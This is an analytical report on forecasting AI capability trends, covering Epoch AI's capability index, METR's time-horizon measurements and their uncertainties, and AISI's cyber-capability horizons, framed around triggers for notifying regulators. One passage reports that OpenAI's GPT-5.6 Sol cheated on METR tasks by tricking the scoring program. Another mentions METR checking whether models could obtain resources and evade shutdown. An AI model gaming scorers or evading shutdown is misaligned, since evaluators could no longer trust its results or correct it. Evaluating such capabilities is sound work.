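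That quadratic fits the past worse than either reasoning curve, and one close forecast is weak evidence for it. Epoch AI may also have revised the index since the earlier table, and Fable 5.2's score is probably uncertain by several points. I would still use the straight line as the baseline for the next release, because it fits well and has few constants to argue about. For a forecast a year ahead, the line's prediction interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the line is the right curve.

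### A new rate or a one-off gain

Analysts agree that the index began rising faster in 2024, but they can interpret the change in different ways. One interpretation is that AI progress has shifted to a lasting faster pace. Another is that developers made a large one-time gain by discovering how to train models to reason, and that progress will return to its old pace once that gain is exhausted.

The data no longer fit the simplest version of the one-off gain, in which reasoning models raised the record once and the frontier then resumed its old pace of 8 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, scored 136.6 in September 2024. At the old pace, the record would have reached about 151 by June 2026, but it was 162.5. Reasoning models' lead over non-reasoning models also grew. Twelve days after o1-mini, Google released a non-reasoning model that scored about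 4 points less, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 was more than 9 points ahead of the best non-reasoning model.

Two years of data cannot rule out a slower version of the one-off gain. Developers who had used little compute for reinforcement learning could multiply that amount many times within a few years, and each increase would raise scores. They could not keep multiplying it as quickly once it made up a large share of their total compute. Progress would look like a new steady rate for several years and then slow.

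Reasoning may not explain the whole acceleration. Ho and colleagues used a program to locate the breakpoint, and the result was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The pace after that date was 1.95 times the pace before it. Epoch AI reports that non-reasoning models progressed at an average of only 6 points a year, but their pace changed sharply. The record rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. Non-reasoning models therefore also seem to have sped up.

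The flat first year may be partly due to measurement error. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from about 121 to 130. If its true score were 121 and the later scores were right, the record would have risen by almost 6 points in that year, and the acceleration would be much smaller. Epoch AI also advises caution with all estimates from before 2023, which are even less certain.

The program that found the breakpoint is not very reliable either. Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data and counted an acceleration whenever the slope ratio passed 2. The ratio in the real data was 1.95, just short of that threshold. When the simulated pace doubled for all models and the noise was moderate, the program detected the change within two to three months. But when the pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend using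 such a test only to flag possible accelerations for investigation. Epoch AI's later comparison of curves is stronger evidence for the 2024 change because it favors curves that predict well.

Whether the current rate lasts depends on what drives it. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues looked at Meta's Llama models, where models of different sizes share a training recipe. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points. Compute could not explain about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained at the frontier each year, so better methods would account for a little over half of the improvement. The split is very uncertain, since their range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. If the central estimate is right, progress would slow by almost half if training compute stopped growing.

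AI systems that help with research could instead speed up progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that they were speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Extrapolating a straight line assumes that the influences on the pace of progress roughly cancel out or stay as they are.

### Which benchmarks count

The ECI reduces a model to one number, although models have different strengths. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 71% of the variation on average. The errors were partly systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which asks models to locate photographs, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. An index with more programming tests would therefore have ranked Anthropic's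 models higher.

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a new model looks like a large advance or a step backwards. thezvi lists Fable 5.2's score on Terminal-Bench-Science as 74.6%, compared with 58.7% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, however, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%.

The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two halves and entered them separately, its questions would count about twice as much. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results for single questions, which would solve this problem, but they lack the data for many benchmarks. Their outside sources also test models with different harnesses, and when a model has several results, Ho and colleagues use the highest. A developer that tries more settings can therefore gain a few points without a better model.

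There are too few benchmarks of suitable difficulty for the newest models. To estimate a model's capability precisely, analysts need benchmarks on which it scores somewhere in the middle. A very high score gives only a lower bound on its capability, and a very low one gives only an upper bound. Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider's harness but only 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, so neither result gives a precise estimate of its capability.

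New hard benchmarks don't fix this immediately. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the S-curve is flat. The method could then overestimate the capability of the first model to do well on such a test, making an ordinary advance look like a jump. The estimate should improve as more models reach the middle of the curve, but models can pass through it quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 30% to 79% in about four months. A body that relies on the index would need to introduce each new test while older ones still distinguish between the best models, and exclude it from the trigger until several models have scored in the middle range on both the new test and the older ones.

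## The length of tasks AI can complete, over time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It covers fewer skills than the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but working time is a more familiar unit, and a ten-point gain on the index doesn't show what a model can now do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for four hours.

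### From human working times to a trend line

METR first measures how long tasks take people. From January 2026 it used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take a person between a second and about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

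Next, each AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and the program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50% whatever the value of β, so h is the time horizon. METR looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and it gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. A made-up model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 would have these success rates:

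| Human time | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 96% | 84% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be an hour.

The last step is to fit a trend line, which *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss 2026) describes as an ordinary least-squares regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

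### Doubling times and the choice of window

METR has published very different doubling times, depending on which models it included. The first row below comes from its March 2025 paper and the other two from its January 2026 table. The last column shows the horizon each doubling time implies for a model released a year after one with a five-hour horizon.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Expected horizon |
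|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 17 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

Suppose the next model has a horizon of 34 hours. It would be seven months ahead of trend on the first line, exactly on trend on the middle line, and four months behind on the third. Whether a company has to notify anyone can therefore depend solely on the start date of the data.

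The estimates differ between windows partly because the pace seems to have changed. Epoch AI's index also sped up in 2024. A line that starts in 2019 averages the old pace with the new one. A later start date avoids this but leaves fewer models, each with a noisy horizon. For example, if six models appear at even intervals over one year, the true doubling time is 89 days, and each horizon has an independent error of up to a factor of two either way (a 95% range), the fitted doubling time could easily fall between 69 and 126 days. With 18 models over three years, the range would narrow to 84 to 95 days, but three years is long enough for the pace to change again.

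Estimates based on a recent window can shift quickly. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. In January 2026, METR's line for all models since 2024 gave 89 days. By then the data included later releases, and METR had enlarged its task suite. A trigger written in August 2025 using Greenblatt's rate for that year would have been based on horizons growing 6.5-fold over the next year. The January rate implied 17-fold growth.

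### The ceiling of the task suite

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even the enlarged suite had only 5 tasks of 16 hours or longer. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data and depends on a handful of results.

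METR calculates the error bars on its time-horizon estimates by bootstrapping over task families, tasks within each family and attempts at each task. The estimate varies little between samples when a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, but near the top of that range, a sample that happens to omit a few failed tasks can make the estimate several times higher.

Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The last column of this table gives the full width of each interval in months of progress, assuming a doubling time of four months.

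| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up earlier model | 1 hour | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 11 months |

The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than those for the two Opus models, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite and gave only a lower bound for this model. A trigger set at six months ahead of trend could not have worked with any of the last three measurements, because a model exactly on trend could have produced an estimate that far ahead.

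Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than estimates of a single model's horizon. All models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks raises every model's horizon. But METR calculates each model's interval separately, and outsiders can't work out the uncertainty of the difference between two models from those intervals alone. A better test would be to repeatedly draw a random sample of tasks, re-estimate both models' horizons on it, and record the ratio. Kwa adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

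METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The low figure presumably counts cheating as failure and the high one as success. Neither choice is clearly right, because tricking the scoring program doesn't show whether the model can do the task. The range covers more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. Longer tasks alone would not solve this problem. A notification trigger would need a rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating, written before anyone tests the model.

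The measurements also arrive irregularly. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take a while to measure a new model or may skip it. The last model on the chart was Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and the updated chart did not appear until November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in between, so a regulator who relied on the chart would have had no time horizon for it for more than two months.

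### How analysis choices move the estimate

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon calculations. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and a shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress.

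The logistic curve causes a similar distortion. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A developer that eliminated its model's failures on short tasks could therefore make the model look less advanced.

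METR tried eleven other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, and the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. When METR dropped the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. The reduction still equals three months of progress, and it comes from only 34 of the tasks.

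Errors in the human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts by human testers are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Several of the tasks that appear longest probably only look long because the testers were slow or the estimate was too high. This inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction method gave a reduction of around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

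Most of these errors affect the doubling time much less than the horizons. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the trend line would move up without getting steeper. An error that grows with a model's ability changes the slope, but often only slightly. If the March correction had grown steadily from nothing to 20% over a two-year window, a doubling time of 89 days would have lengthened to about 93. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many other curves of success against task length still produce an exponential trend.

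Kwa defends the original paper by arguing that its most important results were the long-run slope and the date at which the line reaches a month of human work, and that the horizon of any particular model mattered less. The tasks varied in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a sizable error in the human times would hardly change the slope. However, his colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times. If METR systematically misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

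This is a reasonable defense of the chart as a record of progress, but it helps a notification trigger less, because a new model's residual is only as reliable as the single measurement of its horizon. A regulator could know the doubling time to within a few days and still not know whether the latest model was on trend.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Moss fitted four models of progress to METR's data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. One reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do any task a human can would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. Kwa accepts that argument but warns that there is little data on how fast the doubling time would shrink. In one well-known forecasting model, he says, changing this assumption moves the predicted arrival of fully automated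 coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Equal multiples and equal steps

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, using the same curve for all the models. The fuller of their two versions also allows individual tasks and task families to be easier or harder than their length suggests.

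The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by leaving out groups of task families and predicting the results on them. Their estimates scored better than a logistic baseline on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so this criticism applies mainly to the chart's middle years.

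Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less evidence than they seem to. If attempts were independent, as the logistic method assumes, a model would either pass all its attempts at a task or fail them all about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than single attempts at eight different tasks, and a company can't make up for a small task suite by running it more often.

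Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these ability estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a log scale (R² of 0.996). They matched METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own method did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. A trigger could be based on the ability estimates, with conversion to hours only to explain the result to officials.

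Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any scale of AI capability can have equal steps. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI capability guarantees that each extra unit is the same improvement. If Lewis is right, comparing the size of a jump this year with one three years ago is partly a matter of convention. This matters less for a trigger, which mostly compares a new model with its recent predecessors.

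New, longer tasks could bring the problem back, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond about 30 hours. If 30-hour and 120-hour tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a slight improvement could raise a model's horizon from 30 to 120 hours and put it eight months ahead of trend, even though its success rate on each task had barely changed. If difficulty rose unusually steeply over that range, a large improvement would hardly move the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's success rate at fixed task lengths, such as one hour or 16 hours, which would reveal both problems. A trigger could require these rates to rise along with the horizon.

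### Realism and the 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin mainly complains that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about the real world. A program can score every task, which favors tasks with clear answers. None involves working or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin took these points from METR's paper and credits the organization for its openness about them. He is harsher about the human testers, whom he describes as a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

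Kwa agrees with much of this. He says METR's testers were skilled professionals, but top engineers at AI companies would be faster, and different conventions for timing people could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He also acknowledges that developers can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning. He thinks it would be difficult for METR to avoid overestimating real-world performance, because it would need tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on.

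The method gives very different horizons in different fields. In METR's follow-up work, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, recommends reading such horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the type of task and the choice of human comparison. Some supporters of METR's chart argue that similar trends in many fields make it more credible. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that the other benchmarks share the chart's flaws, because annotators guessed many of the human times and companies train their models intensively for all of these tests.

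A changing bias is a bigger problem for a trend baseline than a constant one. If models have always done ten times better on METR's tasks than on real work, the line is too high but its slope is right, and a jump still shows up. If developers train on such tasks more every year, the bias grows and the line is also too steep. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence of a large gap, reporting that its agents' success rate in October was 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such data and the METR trend is widening.

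Critics including Witkin and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also object to the 50% bar, arguing that an employee who failed half their assignments would not keep the job for long. Witkin notes that METR's chart for 80% success shows a similar rate of improvement but much shorter tasks. Kwa replies that METR never meant a four-hour horizon to imply that people can hand over four-hour tasks, and that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. But METR can't measure such high rates with its current tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve.

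The 50% bar is more defensible for a notification trigger than for a forecast of automation. A company that wants to replace an accountant needs reliability, whereas someone attacking a computer network can often try again after a failure. At a 50% success rate, three independent attempts produce at least one success 88% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the attacker's chance against any single target is lower than that, but an attacker can also choose among many targets.

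Fixed success rates also invite the opposite criticism. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so requiring 50% or 80% success at every length holds AI to a standard that humans may not meet on the longest tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with human success rates and concludes that METR's chart probably understates the rate of progress towards human-level performance. The horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years, and the author says that such estimates depend heavily on how good the human testers were. Using a stronger human comparison moved the projected date for reaching human level from early to late 2026. METR excludes failed human attempts from its task times, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and a trigger based on human success rates would need much better data on those failures.

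### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the old suite with TH2, a new version of the measure described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

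That is about 110 days, between the January table's 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. It also roughly agrees with the older measurements. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and Astra had one of 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled about every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different suites and the first had a very wide error bar, but it suggests that the longer tasks have not revealed a sudden break in the trend.

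Kinniment and colleagues also present a capability index called MCI and a set of robustness checks. A second measure is useful because of the problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and the old suite's ceiling. If a new model jumps on one measure but not the other, analysts should suspect the way they modeled the results before concluding that AI progress has accelerated. A notification trigger would have to state which measure counts or require a jump on both, in which case it would miss some real jumps.

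Evaluators can't directly compare a horizon measured on TH2 with a line fitted to the old suite, since the new tasks may be easier or harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. They would have to run some older models on the new tasks and fit a new line before judging a new model. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so a regulator should secure access to them in advance.

Models did worst on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't easily check such work, so the horizon's steady growth may be a poor guide to progress on it.

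A score of zero on the evaluation-design task also provides no trend to extrapolate. If a model designs useful evaluations next year, nobody will be able to say how many months ahead of trend it is, even though that ability could matter more for automating AI research than another doubling in the length of programming tasks AI can complete. For skills like this, a trigger would need a fixed condition, such as a model producing its first evaluation that METR's staff would use.

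## How published extrapolations turned out

One simple way to test METR's doubling times is to project one model's time horizon forward to a later model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, 407 days later. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would double 3.1 times in that period, to 8.6 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Growing from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, or 524 days, so the model arrived 117 days ahead of the projection.

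| Doubling time | METR's publication date | Expected horizon on 7 April 2026 | Position of a 16-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | March 2025 | 3.9 hours | 14 months ahead |
| 131 days | January 2026 | 8.6 hours | 4 months ahead |
| 89 days | January 2026 | 24 hours | almost 2 months behind |

Only the first row is a real forecast over the whole period. METR fitted the other two lines when only about ten weeks of the 407 days remained. A forecaster in January 2026 would also have started from a newer model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that starting point, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead on the slowest line, 3 months ahead on the middle line, and roughly on trend on the fastest. The lead on the slowest line halves because Opus 4.5 was already well above it.

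Across METR's 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, Mythos Preview could be anywhere from on the 131-day line to more than 11 months ahead of it. If METR's March 2026 correction lowered the starting value by 10%, the lead over the 207-day line grows by a month. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February. Counting from that date adds six weeks to every lead, if the early version was equally capable. Mythos Preview stays ahead of the 207-day line under all of these changes, but whether it was a surprise relative to the other two lines depends on them.

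### METR's six-month bound

In November 2025, METR used its trend to set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do within six months. It was evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR wanted to know whether further development could soon lead to either of two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can obtain resources and evade shutdown on its own.

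METR drew many random samples from its data. From each sample, it estimated the new model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, then projected that growth forward. It started each projection 60 days in the past because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too short for either danger.

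OpenAI's next models stayed within the limit, as far as outsiders can tell. Aigazine reports that METR measured a time horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, less than half the worst case. This is only weak evidence that METR set the limit at the right level, because a limit at the 97.5th percentile should nearly always hold. OpenAI may also have had stronger unreleased models.

Anthropic's models came much closer. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April, though its interval was wide and the true value could have been below 13 hours 25 minutes. METR had never claimed that the limit applied to other companies, but a government that had applied it to the whole industry would have seen the worst case exceeded within five months. As an industry-wide limit, it would have been out of date almost immediately, because Anthropic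 released Opus 4.5 in the same month as METR's report, with a horizon nearly twice as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

It is also doubtful that METR's tasks at the time could have revealed a breach. To estimate the longest horizon the tasks could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any model on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, which rose to 15 hours 35 minutes when METR excluded seven tasks that seemed faulty. The worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore near or beyond the longest horizon the tasks could measure.

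METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 had covered only "incremental" development, which it defined as gains no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR recognized that this definition was circular, because any larger gain would fall outside it, and decided to define future forecasts by calendar time or compute. The six-month limit still assumed that there would be no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that the model's abilities were in line with the growth in effective training compute. A limit with these exclusions can help a company plan its safety work, but it leaves out the cases that a duty to report surprises is mainly meant to cover.

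### Forecasts that the pace would change

Forecasters can also try to predict when a trend will change. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that developers would scale up reinforcement learning well enough that horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. No model passed eight hours in METR's estimates until Opus 4.6, six months later.

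*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, instead predicted a slowdown. It estimated that the doubling time was then about 3.5 months and predicted that it would return to the earlier seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' compute and could no longer grow so quickly. Its chart showed the slowdown complete by the end of 2026. A commenter saw early signs of the slowdown in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their old slope after o3.

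In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months from its new task suite, so the predicted slowdown had not shown up by then. It could still come in 2027, and a line fitted to several years of models is slow to show a recent change. Two cases are too few to judge this kind of forecasting, but both forecasts had plausible reasons behind them, and in both cases continuing the recent rate would have been more accurate so far.

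### Cyber capability in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks time horizons for hacking. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's 80% horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time.

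AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two successive estimates of how quickly horizons double. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026, it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI made the February estimate in advance but internally, so outsiders could not have used it.

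The February trend had seemed robust. When AISI removed any single model from the data, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No one model determined the slope, but the next model could still depart from the trend.

AISI can't say exactly how far ahead the two models were, because it had almost no tasks they couldn't solve. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. For comparison, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which six months of growth at the February rate would have raised to about 39 minutes.

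The same model, Mythos Preview, hardly affected the trend for software tasks. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software had been doubling every 4.2 months if Mythos Preview is excluded, and every 4 months if it is included. A notification trigger that tracked only general programming ability could therefore have missed a large departure from the trend in hacking.

AISI's results also improved between two versions of Mythos Preview. Besides the short tasks, AISI uses two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an AI agent must attack from beginning to end. The newer version was the first model to complete both. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one range and in 3 of 10 on the other, which no model had solved before. A trigger that requires testing only when a company announces a new model could miss this kind of improvement.

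Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures how many months ahead of trend models were. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index called the Cyber-ECI, and drew a straight trend line from early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An early version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, and some of the public argument over whether Mythos was exceptional came from people comparing different versions.

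Epoch AI published the index in June 2026, two months after the model appeared, so the 7-month lead was calculated in hindsight. The team already knew that Mythos was unusual when it chose the benchmarks and the start of the trend. Much of the lead comes from a few tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack. These tests were new, and scores on several older ones were so close to the maximum that they barely separated Mythos from GPT-5.5. A trigger written in 2025 around the tests available then would probably have registered a smaller lead.

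The index covers exploiting vulnerabilities much better than finding them, for which Epoch AI found no suitable unsaturated benchmark. Epoch AI instead looked at the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations had recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for securing important software, so organizations may have found more mainly because they searched more. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

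Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5, followed in June and was only modestly better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. This could mean that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but two months of progress at a faster rate might also produce a gain of about this size.

### A dated forecast for software agents

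*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made forecasts that are easier to check because they state a score and a date. In February 2025, it predicted how well AI agents would do at the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning).

They first compared six methods on 38 older models. Two predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted one of two general measures of capability, then converted it into a score with an S-curve. One measure was the first principal component of several benchmarks, similar to the one Ruan and colleagues used. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

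For the backtest, the team sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models in each test.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
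| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from dates, then scores from Elo ratings. This method came second in their backtest, but they chose it because nearly all leading models had Elo ratings, while many lacked the benchmark results needed to calculate the principal component. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provided little information about errors a year ahead.

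The "low-elicitation" forecast for SWE-bench Verified assumed a simple agent with a few basic tools, while the "high-elicitation" forecast used the best publicly reported results, which often came from software tailored to the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
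| SWE-bench Verified, best agents, January 2026 | 87% | about 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agents, January 2026 | 54% | about 77% |
| Best agents reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | by September 2026 |
| Best agents reach 90% on Cybench | December 2026 (95% interval April 2026 to April 2029) | close to the ceiling by April 2026 |

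The forecast for the best agents was good. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% by Anthropic's own figure, 6 points below the prediction (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). Test conditions alone could explain a miss of that size, because changing the size of the virtual machine moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic research cited in gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April, a month after the predicted date for 90%.

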